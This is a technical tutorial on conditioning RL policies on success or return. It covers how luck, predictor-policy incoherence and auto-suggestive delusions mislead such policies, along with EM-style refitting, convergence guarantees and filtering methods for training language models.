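The reward is −1 for every step until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure, and $V$ is a network's prediction of the reward still to come. The estimate measures whether the robot made more progress toward finishing over the next 50 steps than the network predicted. Using $V$ for the steps after that averages out their luck, but luck during the 50 steps remains in the label. During pre-training, the team instead used the result of the whole run, which includes all the luck after the action.

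The example shows how much this can matter:

| What the policy conditions on | Probability of the risky action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the data policy) | 50% | 2.5 |
| A return of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| The faithful label | 40% | 3 |
| A positive advantage estimated from one run | 33% | 3.3 |
| The top quarter of those estimates | 100% | 0 |
| A positive true advantage | 0% | 5 |

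When each action's value is estimated from a single run, the risky action is labeled good only when it pays off, which is half the time, while the safer action is always labeled good. If a stricter threshold labels only the top quarter of actions good, all of them are risky actions that happened to pay off. The policy then does as badly as one conditioned on a return of 10.

Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of their new data counted as good. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%. A threshold this strict is safe only if skill explains most of the differences between good and bad stretches of movement.

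On that folding task, the team compared advantage conditioning with two other ways of using the same data. Advantage-weighted regression imitates all the actions but gives the better ones more weight. The other method was a version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Advantage conditioning completed far more items per hour than either. With weighted regression, the robot succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO remained stable only when the team allowed very small policy changes, and then it performed poorly. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

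These are strong results on real machines, but they don't test the gambling problem, because chance probably matters much less in folding a shirt than the quality of the movements. In 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the related problem of how a robot should learn from recordings of mixed quality. Their method trains a network to predict the label directly, without first computing a score and applying a threshold.

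*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the version of the method by Frans and colleagues, training with the "good" label amounts to learning one policy from all the data and another from the actions with positive estimated advantage. An action that got its label through luck therefore influences the result just as it would if we filtered the data.

Strengthening the conditioning means raising the label's probability to the power $w$. If each action has a fixed yes-or-no label, this should change nothing, because powers of 0 and 1 are still 0 and 1. Frans and colleagues noticed that changing $w$ still improved performance in their experiments. Noisy labels could be part of the reason. In the example, the risky action gets a good single-run label half the time, and the safer action always does. With $w = 3$, these rates become 0.125 and 1, so the probability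 of the risky action falls from 33% to 11% and the expected return rises to 4.4. Stronger conditioning can't fix the problem with the stricter threshold, though, because the safer action never gets a good label there.

When an action can be repeated from the same state, as in a simulator, averaging its results before labelling it reduces the effect of luck. With five attempts per action, the risky action's chance of a good label falls from 50% to 19%, and the conditioned policy's expected return rises from 3.3 to 4.2.

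## Account for the agent's own later choices and for hidden information

Averaging out luck scores an action correctly only if the agent taking it has the same information as the agent in the data and will make later choices the same way. A conditioned policy will usually make better choices later, and it may have less information. Either difference can lead it to choose badly, even if nothing in the environment is random.

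### The three-card game

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always pay 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart pays 1 half the time. All other sequences pay nothing. The best player therefore picks three diamonds.

Suppose the data come from players who choose at random. After opening with a diamond, they pick two more diamonds only a quarter of the time. After opening with a heart, they win half the time. Conditioning on a win therefore gives

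$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid O) = \frac{\frac12\times\frac14}{\frac12\times\frac14+\frac12\times\frac12} = \frac13$$

Once the conditioned policy has opened with a diamond, it always picks two more, because no other continuation wins. Opening with a diamond would therefore win every time, but the policy usually avoids it. It wins 67% of its games, compared with 37.5% for the random players. That is consistent with Russo's guarantee, but well short of 100%.

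Douglas and colleagues call this fault predictor-policy incoherence. The policy chooses its opening as if a random player will make the later moves, although it will make them itself. Luck doesn't cause the fault, since the faithful label would give the same policy if a heart opening always gave a return of 0.5.

The problem gets worse as plans get longer. In a ten-round version where only ten diamonds win, the policy would open with a diamond 0.4% of the time. A few experts in the data barely help, because most players who open with a diamond are random players, who usually waste it. If one player in a hundred always picks diamonds, the policy's chance of opening with a diamond in the three-round game rises from 33% to 35%, and with one in ten it rises to 49%.

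### Too cautious about its own skill

Incoherence makes actions look worse than they are, the opposite of what conditioning on luck does. With a faithful label, the conditioned policy does at least as well as the prior policy from every state, so success rates computed as if the agent will follow the prior later are never too high. They are furthest below the true rates for plans that need several good moves in a row.

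This caution is about skill, not risk. In the card game, the policy passes up a certain win for a coin toss, which an observer could easily mistake for a preference for risk.

Control as inference has the same fault because it penalizes leaving the prior. Picking two more diamonds for certain incurs a KL penalty of $2\log 2$, while opening with a heart lowers the objective by only $\log 2$, through its lower chance of winning. The advantage labels used in robotics also have this fault, since they measure how well an action turns out when the old policy continues afterward.

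### Incoherence as a KL divergence

Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, separate two questions that a user might want answered:

- Which action leads to success if the prior policy makes the later choices?
- Which action leads to success if the conditioned policy makes them?

Conditioning answers only the question about the prior policy. To measure the difference, they take a policy $\pi$, compute each action's success rate when $\pi$ itself continues, and build a comparison policy from those rates:

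$$\pi^{\delta}(a \mid s) \propto P_{\pi}(O \mid s,a)^{1/\delta}, \qquad \kappa_\delta(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi^{\delta}(\tau)\big)$$

The incoherence $\kappa_\delta$ is the divergence between the trajectories of the two policies. Both policies act in the same environment, so $\kappa_\delta$ equals the sum over steps of the divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. The temperature $\delta$ sets how strongly the comparison policy favours better actions.

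When the conditioned policy plays the later rounds, opening with a diamond always wins and opening with a heart wins half the time. At $\delta = 1$, the comparison policy therefore opens with a diamond two thirds of the time, while the conditioned policy does so one third of the time. The incoherence is $\frac13\log 2 \approx 0.23$.

A policy can have zero incoherence without being the best one. At $\delta = 1$, the policy that opens with a diamond two thirds of the time has zero incoherence, yet it wins 83% of its games. The best policy, which always picks diamonds, has an incoherence of 0.41, higher than the conditioned policy's. At $\delta = 0.1$ the order reverses, with 0.001 for the best policy and 4.0 for the conditioned one. A low $\delta$ is therefore better for detecting bad play.

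Karwowski and Douglas tested the measure at $\delta = 1$ on 140 small random decision problems. Incoherence tended to be higher where the action that looks best under random play differed from the action that is actually best, with a correlation of 0.40. It also correlated at 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon, a measure of how hard a task is for reinforcement learning.

They also suggest using incoherence to monitor training. Over four rounds of repeated conditioning, return and coherence rose together, with an average within-problem correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that improve every round will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. In the card game, further rounds would eventually raise $\kappa_1$ again while the policy was still improving.

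### An action can reveal what the expert knew

The other fault arises when the agent in the data had information that the model lacks. Douglas and colleagues use the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before rises and sells before falls, and so always makes a profit. A model trained only on the trades and their results correctly predicts that a purchase by this trader will be profitable.

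If the model chooses the trades itself, it buys and sells at random, because its input doesn't show which way the price will move, and it makes a profit half the time. Yet it still predicts a profit after each of its own trades, because every trade in the data was profitable. The model is treating its own action as evidence of information it didn't have when it chose that action, an error researchers call an auto-suggestive delusion.

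A delusion can distort choices as well as forecasts. Suppose half the records come from such traders and half from savers who buy bonds and profit 80% of the time. Conditioning on profit raises the model's probability of trading from 50% to 56%. But the model's own trades succeed only half the time, so conditioning lowers its overall success rate from 65% to 63%. Russo's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the new policy has access to the same state as the policy that produced the data.

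### Actions as interventions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the error to the direction of cause and effect. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. In the data, $\theta$ influenced the expert's choice of $a$, so seeing $a$ tells an onlooker something about $\theta$. When the model chooses $a$ without access to $\theta$, that link is gone. Causal notation marks such a choice as $do(a)$, an intervention. The two posteriors are

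$$P(\theta \mid a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a),o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a)$$

An intervention removes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the agent can learn from the effects of its action but not from having chosen it. The forecast before anything happens changes in the same way:

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a)$$

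For the stock trader this gives a 50% chance of profit, which is correct.

Using the formula requires knowing what caused what. If the model's purchase were large enough to push the price up, it would be right to treat the purchase as evidence of a rise. The recorded trades and profits would look the same whether or not the purchase moved the price, so a user can't choose the right formula from those records alone.

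Conditioning on success can cause a delusion before the agent acts. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, and conditioning on reaching that goal makes favourable hidden facts look more likely, as with the founders who had rich parents.

### Why experience may not correct a delusion

Ortega and colleagues show with five slot-machine arms that the agent can fail to notice its mistake after a few bad results. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

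Suppose the imitating agent gives an arm a 20% probability of being the best, then pulls it and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 3, lowering the probability to 8%. But if the agent also counts its own pull as an expert's choice, it also multiplies those odds by 6, and the probability rises to 33%. Over many pulls of a bad arm, its odds typically grow about 3.5-fold per pull, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong arm with experience.

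Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of this agent. It mostly repeated a bad arm in two of them and happened to settle on the best arm in the third. When they treated its past actions as interventions, the agent explored more and moved towards the best arm in all three runs.

### Reliable experts can make it worse

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) used the same task to test how noise affects the harm from an agent treating its own actions as evidence. The experiments varied the expert from perfectly reliable to completely random, and the best arm's payout rate from 100% to 50%. The agent that treated its actions as interventions performed about as well as the expert throughout, while the agent that treated them as evidence did so only when the expert's choices were noisier than the environment.

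The odds explain this pattern. A random expert's choices carry no information, so an agent that mistakes its own actions for the expert's is not misled. The agent is also safer in a predictable environment, because the results quickly outweigh the false evidence. The delusion is worst when the expert is reliable and the environment is noisy, so removing mistakes from the demonstrations can make it worse. With the 60% expert, pulling a bad arm counts as evidence against that arm on average only if the best arm gives a reward more than about 90% of the time and the others less than 10%.

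Vuorio and colleagues also trained a network by ordinary imitation. Its choices closely matched those of the exact conditional policy, both on the expert's recorded runs and when the network acted on its own. The exact policy did much worse than the expert when acting on its own, so more accurate prediction would not have helped. Tests on the recorded runs alone would have missed this failure.

The next experiments used three simulated control tasks with some added randomness. Depending on the task, the expert knew which control fired which engine of a spacecraft, how fast a robot should run, or where a four-legged robot had to go, while the imitator had to work this out. Ordinary imitation performed much worse than the same method given the hidden fact.

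To fix this, they first train a network to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, using runs whose actions don't depend on the true fact. They then train the policy on the expert's demonstrations, with the inferred fact as an extra input. On two of the three tasks, this matched a method that can query the expert for an action in each new situation, and it came close on the third.

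The remedy needs access to the environment. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues prove that it is possible in principle, but only if the hidden fact stays fixed during each demonstration and the demonstrations are infinitely long and include every action in every state infinitely often. No real dataset meets these conditions.

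### Padlocks and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues studied both faults by training small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on games. They then retrained each model on records of the actions it took in play and their real results.

The delusion experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game. The other five changed between games, and only the expert knew their correct settings. A model trained on expert games learned that the lock opens once the expert has set the last switches, so it also predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses. The experiment measured delusion as the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances of the lock opening. Retraining reduced it from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.39.

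Retraining hardly changed how often the model opened the lock, which went from 16.3% to 17.1% of games. It mostly corrected the model's predictions about its guesses and did little to improve the guesses themselves. The expert data were still valuable, since a model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

To study incoherence, the team trained a Decision Transformer-style model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random, recorded 10,000 games, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. The KL columns compare the model's moves with and without conditioning on a win, which was the team's original measure of incoherence.

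| Model asked for a win | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | KL, moving first | KL, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The model's scores improved, even in games where it moved second, although it always moved first in the retraining data. Incoherence fell and then rose again. The theory predicts only that incoherence vanishes after unlimited rounds, so the rise doesn't refute the theory. But the experiment also doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better play.

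### Language models that read their own text

Ortega and colleagues apply the same analysis to chatbots. A user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but a standard language model processes both in the same way. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model generates a guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. The guess is now part of the text. People who write such a sentence usually know who the author is, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

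Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured a related effect. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the models' earlier answers to control how many contained errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

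The hidden fact here is the writer's competence. A text full of mistakes probably comes from someone who will make more, so a model trained to continue texts may make more mistakes when continuing this one. Sinha and colleagues propose this explanation, though their experiment establishes the effect but not its cause. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a simple counter where they failed to maintain the running total, because the counter only required adding one.

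### Tell luck, incoherence and delusion apart

All three faults remain even with unlimited data and perfect prediction, so a low prediction error doesn't rule any of them out. A tester can separate them by making the agent take a randomly chosen action, regardless of any hidden facts, and varying who makes the later choices. The table applies this test to the card game, the stock trader and the earlier bet with a target of 10, where A always returns 1 and B returns 10 once in a hundred tries.

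| Action | Average return in the data | Success rate in the data | Success when forced, old policy continues | Success when forced, conditioned policy continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet: A | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bet: B | 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Cards: diamond first | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Cards: heart first | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stock: buy | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

**Luck** shows up in the earlier check on success labels, because average returns and success rates rank A and B in opposite orders. Forcing the action changes nothing, because the success rates were accurate and the problem was the label.

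A tester can detect **delusion** by forcing the action and checking whether the success rate changes. In the data, the purchase succeeded every time because the trader chose when to buy.

**Incoherence** occurs when the success rate rises once the conditioned policy makes the later choices. It affects the decision if the rate rises more for some actions than for others, as it does for the diamond opening.

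If the expert who produced the data isn't available to continue after a forced action, the tester can let the unconditioned model continue instead. That model imitates the expert but lacks the expert's hidden knowledge. Skipping this step is risky because delusion and incoherence can cancel out. If an action succeeds 50% of the time in the data, 25% when forced, and 50% once the conditioned policy continues, a tester who compares only the first and last figures would miss both problems.

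## Repeat the refit until the policy is optimal

Retraining a conditioned policy on data it generates can remove its incoherence. In the three-card game, random players usually wasted a diamond opening, so the policy trained on their wins opened with a diamond only a third of the time. But that policy never wastes the opening, so a new policy trained on its wins opens with a diamond half the time. Two more rounds raise the share to two thirds and then to four fifths. Over all three rounds, the win rate climbs from 67% to 90%.

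Refitting means repeatedly training a new policy on the successes of the last one. It also works in the ten-round version of the game, where the first conditioned policy opens with a diamond 0.4% of the time. Each refit doubles the odds of a diamond opening, so the 16th policy opens with one more than 99% of the time.

### Expectation-maximization

Statisticians have a general method for this kind of loop, expectation-maximization (EM), which fits a model by alternating between two steps. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, with returns of zero or more. For any distribution $q$ over trajectories, Jensen's inequality gives

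$$\log J(\pi) = \log\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

Each round raises the right-hand side in two steps.

1. **E-step.** Keep the current policy $\pi_k$ and choose the $q$ that turns the inequality into an equality. This is $q_k(\tau) = p_{\pi_k}(\tau)R(\tau)/J(\pi_k)$, the policy's own runs weighted by their return. If returns are 0 or 1, it contains only the successful runs.
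2. **M-step.** Keep $q_k$ and choose the policy that makes the right-hand side largest. The policy can't change the starting state or the transitions, so this amounts to maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{q_k}\big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$, which is ordinary training to predict the actions in the weighted runs.

After the E-step, the right-hand side equals $\log J(\pi_k)$. The M-step cannot lower the right-hand side, and $\log J(\pi_{k+1})$ is at least as large as its new value, so expected return cannot fall.

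The argument still holds if the M-step is imperfect, because any policy that predicts the weighted runs better than $\pi_k$ does has a higher expected return than $\pi_k$. We can check a trained network by setting aside some successful runs and comparing how well the old and new policies predict the actions in those runs. The comparison can be wrong if there are too few of them.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, weight each action by the return from that point on. On average, this weight is $Q_k(s,a)$, the action's value when $\pi_k$ makes the later choices. The best fit to weighted actions reproduces their weighted frequencies, so

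$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)}$$

This is the earlier formula for conditioning on success, with $\pi_k$ in place of $\pi_0$.

### From Hinton's procedure to robots

Dayan and Hinton made the connection to EM in 1997, for problems without a sequence of states. In 2006, Toussaint and Storkey extended it to sequences with a trick that avoids exponential labels. They let the run end at a random time $T$, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, and count only the reward at that moment as the probability of success. The overall chance of success is then

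$$\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_T]$$

which is the expected discounted return multiplied by a constant. An agent that maximizes this probability also maximizes expected discounted return, even when outcomes are random.

Peters and Schaal brought the approach to robot control in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), which treats each control decision as a problem with an immediate reward. Other researchers soon extended reward-weighted regression to whole episodes and to learning robot movements. In 2019, Peng and colleagues adapted it to deep networks and to data from older policies.

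EM needs nonnegative rewards, so many of these methods first transform the reward, often with an exponential. Peters and Schaal claimed that a large class of increasing transformations leaves the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues show that this is false, and their proof allows only linear ones. In the earlier bet, the risky action returned 0 one time in ten and −20 otherwise, while the safe action returned −5. With an exponential label at $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the risky action by about 15. The policy chooses it 94% of the time after one round and 99.5% after two, because refitting improves the success rate under whatever label the user chose.

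### Why luck doesn't build up

Even with the faithful label, every E-step selects lucky runs. In the bet, the gamble succeeded in every selected run that took the risky action. But the M-step fits the policy only to the actions in these runs, and the next policy acts in the real environment. In the new data, the risky action therefore again succeeds 10% of the time, against 75% for the safe action.

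Suppose instead that a program also learned the transitions from the successful runs and simulated the next round with them. From the second round on, the gamble would appear to succeed every time. The probability of gambling would then develop as follows:

| Round | New runs in the real environment | Transitions learned from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 19% |
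| 9 | about 1 in 75 million | 57% |

Someone who refits inside a learned simulator should therefore train the simulator on failed runs as well as successful ones.

Levine's correction also keeps the true transitions, but it minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$, where $q$ is the exact posterior. The M-step minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\pi)$, which only requires predicting the actions in successful runs. This is much easier to do from samples, but a single round corrects less thoroughly.

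### Fast and slow cases

In the two-armed example, the success rates were 0.495 and 0.505. Each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by

$$\frac{0.505}{0.495} \approx 1.0202$$

so the odds grow by about 2% a round. Starting from even odds, the policy needs 35 rounds to reach two to one, 110 to reach nine to one and about 230 to reach 99 to 1. By then its success rate is 0.5049, and the best possible is 0.505.

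Refitting is much faster at correcting a prior that rarely takes a good action. In the earlier example, the prior chose an action with a 90% success rate once in a thousand decisions, while its usual action succeeded 10% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by nine, so its probability rises from 0.1% to 0.9% after one round, then to 7.5%, 42%, 87% and 98% over the next four.

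The return that the label treats as the lowest possible also affects how quickly the policy improves. In the bet where A always returned 1 and B returned 10 once in a hundred tries, refitting with the faithful label brings the policy to odds of 99 to 1 in favor of A in two rounds if the lowest return is 0. If it is −10, reaching those odds takes 54 rounds.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

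Applying the update repeatedly gives

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}Q_j(s,a)$$

The values never fall and have an upper limit, so they converge. From then on, the probability of any action whose value is below the best shrinks relative to the best action's probability by a roughly constant factor each round. The policy ends up concentrated on the actions that are best given how it will behave later, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy. An action that looks bad at first can recover, as the diamond opening did, because its probability shrinks without reaching zero.

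Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that reward-weighted regression reaches an optimal policy. They assume strictly positive rewards, exact values, a policy that can represent any distribution, and a $\pi_0$ that gives every action some probability. Their result covers continuous states and actions if rewards and transitions change smoothly with them. With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimal value eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The factor approaches 1 when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. For the two arms, the proof guarantees that the gap shrinks by 0.9% a round, and it actually shrinks by 2%. With continuous actions, the gap can shrink more slowly than by any constant factor.

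This guarantee doesn't tell a user how many rounds must pass before the constant factor applies. Brun and Sun supply explicit counts for finite problems. They allow rewards of zero, but require a positive value under $\pi_0$ in every state and rule out endless loops that accumulate unlimited reward. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after

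$$k \ge \min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

rounds. Here $D$ is the prior probability of the best actions and $E$ is the value of the best action divided by that of the second-best. For the two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 461 rounds, twice the true number. The proof allows for arms that differ by as much as 1, whereas these differ by 0.01.

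For discounted tasks with many steps, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the largest possible value is 1, and every state has an action worth at least 0.5 under the prior policy. The simplest version of the bound then has $p \approx 98$, so getting within 0.1 of the best value could take more than $10^{98}$ rounds, which is too many for the bound to be useful in practice. Brun and Sun stress that these are worst-case limits and that the method may be much faster on typical problems. Štrupl and colleagues saw smooth convergence from 100 random starting policies in a small four-room maze, though they computed the values exactly rather than estimating them from samples.

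Other algorithms have far better guarantees. Policy iteration, a classical method that switches entirely to the action that looks best in each state, needs a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and only one round for a single decision with known values.

Further rounds can't add an action that the prior never takes, so Brun and Sun prove convergence only to the best policy that uses the prior's actions. The policy also can't improve in a state from which the prior never succeeds, because no successful run contains that state. In the three-card game, refitting to data from players who never open with a diamond would leave the win rate at 50% forever.

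### More rounds or a higher reward scale

Control as inference sharpens a policy by raising $\beta$. Karwowski and Douglas prove that repeated refitting with an exponential label has the same effect when the dynamics are deterministic. One round at $\beta = 1$ gives each trajectory a probability proportional to $p(\tau)e^{R(\tau)}$. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the new policy generates trajectories with exactly this distribution. The next round multiplies by $e^{R(\tau)}$ again, so after $n$ rounds the probability is proportional to $p(\tau)e^{nR(\tau)}$, the same as conditioning once at $\beta = n$.

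Karwowski and Douglas note that drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score has an effect similar to raising $\beta$, but the extra answers must be generated for every query. Refitting lets developers do that extra computation during training instead.

If outcomes are random, the equivalence fails, because the new policy can't reproduce the lucky transitions in the weighted runs. In Karwowski and Douglas's counterexample the difference is tiny. Two rounds give one action a probability of 25/61, and doubling the reward scale gives it 7/17, both about 41%. In the bet with the −20 loss, the difference is enormous:

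- One round at $\beta = 1$ gambles 94% of the time.
- Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ gamble about four times in 100,000.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the safe action succeeds more often, 61% against 22%, and each round of refitting strengthens the policy's preference for it. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reverses the ranking. For a single decision, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ give the same policy as Ito and Kashima's objective with $\lambda = 0.1$, which also separated the policy's sharpness from its attitude to risk. For a decisive policy in a random environment, it is therefore better to keep $\beta$ low and add rounds than to raise $\beta$.

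### One gradient step per round

In practice, a developer trains a network by gradient steps, which are small changes to its parameters, and has to decide how many to take before collecting new runs. Russo shows that taking a single step gives REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that changes the parameters in the direction that raises expected return fastest.

Write $\rho$ for the policy's success rate and $R$ for its return, which is 1 or 0. A standard identity gives the direction in which $\rho$ rises fastest:

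$$\nabla\rho = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Failures contribute nothing to this average. Training on successful runs averages the same sum over successes only, which divides the result by $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Big|\,R=1\Big] = \frac{\nabla\rho}{\rho}$$

The direction is identical, and the choice of step size can absorb the factor $1/\rho$.

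After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. Further steps on the same runs move it towards the older policy's success-conditioned policy, and are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current one. A policy-gradient method that reuses old runs has to correct for this mismatch. Refitting doesn't, because the old policy's runs define its target. This matters when collecting and checking runs takes much more resources than training on them, as it does for robots. But a developer who fits every batch to completion improves the policy only once per batch, and that improvement may be as small as 0.00005 in the two-armed example.

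### Refitting across many goals

Upside-down reinforcement learning trains one policy to pursue many goals and pools their relabelled runs, which can make the policy worse in a single round. Repeating the round doesn't necessarily fix this. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) gives an exact toy example in which the method moves away from a policy that was already optimal.

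The same happens in the earlier example with two goals. Each action reached its usual goal 60% of the time, so the best policy succeeds 60% of the time. Starting from that policy, one round of pooled refitting lowers the success rate to 52%, the same rate it gave from the weaker starting policy, because the pooled runs still contain both actions equally often. Every later batch does too, so the policy stays at 52%.

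If we instead refit each goal's policy only on runs that pursued that goal, its odds of choosing the correct action grow by 50% each round. Starting from even odds, they pass 99 to 1 after 12 rounds.

The loss depends on how random the outcomes are. If each action reached its usual goal 99% of the time, pooled refitting would settle at a success rate of 98.0%, compared with a best possible 99%. With no randomness, it would find the best policy in one round. In 2025, Štrupl and colleagues proved more generally that, near deterministic dynamics, a small change in the transition probabilities changes the policies and values only slightly, both after a fixed number of rounds and in the long run. They also gave the first explicit estimates of these differences.

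### Lucky samples and lost actions

The convergence proofs assume exact success rates, but real batches are finite. If an action happens to be missing from one batch of successes, the policy may never try it again.

Suppose we refit the two-armed policy each round on 100 successful pulls and set each arm's new probability to its share of that batch. When the policy picks each arm half the time, the typical sampling error is ten times the expected gain. The probabilities drift up and down until one arm's probability reaches zero. Biologists use the same model for a slightly favourable gene in a small population, where chance can eliminate the better variant. Their standard formula gives about a 12% chance that the worse arm permanently replaces the better one. With 1,000 successes a round, the chance is around two in a billion.

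Fresh data help even when each batch is small. Suppose we pulled each arm 100 times and then kept reweighting those same results. Each round would shift the policy further toward whichever arm had won more often, without adding any information about which arm is better. About 42% of the time, the policy would converge to the worse arm.

Sampling also removes variety that exact conditioning would preserve. If two arms are equally good, the exact update doesn't change their probabilities, but refitting to a new sample of 100 each round eventually eliminates one. The chance that two independent pulls use different arms falls by an average of 1% per round, so it halves in about 69 rounds. This is a loss for someone who wants a language model to write varied stories, even though the success rate stays the same.

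Russo notes that success conditioning doesn't force exploration, so progress can stall if the policy collapses onto a few actions. He suggests adding exploration when collecting data. When actions are nearly tied, however, even a little exploration can keep the policy from becoming optimal. If the agent in the two-armed example picks an arm at random in 2% of pulls, and we refit on all its successes, the better arm's probability settles at about 71%. At that point, the random pulls cancel the 2% gain in the odds from each refit. The policy would improve further if we gradually reduced the exploration or corrected the weights for the random pulls.

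Networks add another difficulty because they can't fit every state perfectly. Štrupl and colleagues point out that reward-weighted training counts errors more heavily in states that the policy visits often and that already have a high value. A state with a 90% success rate gets nine times the weight of an equally common state with a 10% rate. Štrupl and colleagues expect training with a network to converge at best to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

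### Filtering or policy gradients for language models

Developers of language models sometimes combine the two approaches. According to Russo, DeepSeek-R1's developers trained the reasoning model on filtered successes to stabilize reinforcement learning.

Because the first gradient step is the same on average, any difference in results has to come from other choices, such as how many answers to keep per question. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Keeping every correct answer gives nine examples of the easy question for each example of the hard one, and training then raises the average success rate, as REINFORCE does. Keeping the same number of correct answers for each question instead raises the average logarithm of the success rate, which gives the hard question nine times as much weight relative to the easy one as before.

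Methods also differ in how they use failures. Many policy-gradient methods subtract an average score from each answer's reward, so that training on a wrong answer makes that answer less likely. This reduces noise without changing the average direction of the first step.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla et al., 2024) compared PPO, a policy-gradient method, with repeated filtering and fine-tuning. The filtering method performed best in most cases and needed about as many samples as PPO.

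*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that training only on correct answers was competitive with PPO and GRPO, a method that scores each answer against others to the same question. Filtering improved the model faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. The researchers linked this to a rapid fall in entropy under filtering, which left the model with less variety to learn from. They also found that most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE came from ignoring questions the model had answered wrongly every time. Both studies used small models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and chance does not affect the outcome.

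## Plan when the world itself is uncertain

Refitting can make an action more common only after the policy has happened to try it. An agent that tracks its uncertainty can try an action on purpose to find out whether it works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that standard control as inference gives an agent no reason to do this, because it scores an action by its expected reward under the agent's current beliefs. An action known to give a reward of 0 therefore gets the same score as one that is equally likely to always give 2 or always give −2.

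### One unknown action

In a version of their example, an agent plays many rounds with ten actions. One always pays 1, and eight always pay 0.999. The last pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. A single try reveals which. If more than three rounds remain, the agent should try the unknown action at once, because it loses 3 once if the action is bad but gains 1 in every round if the action is good.

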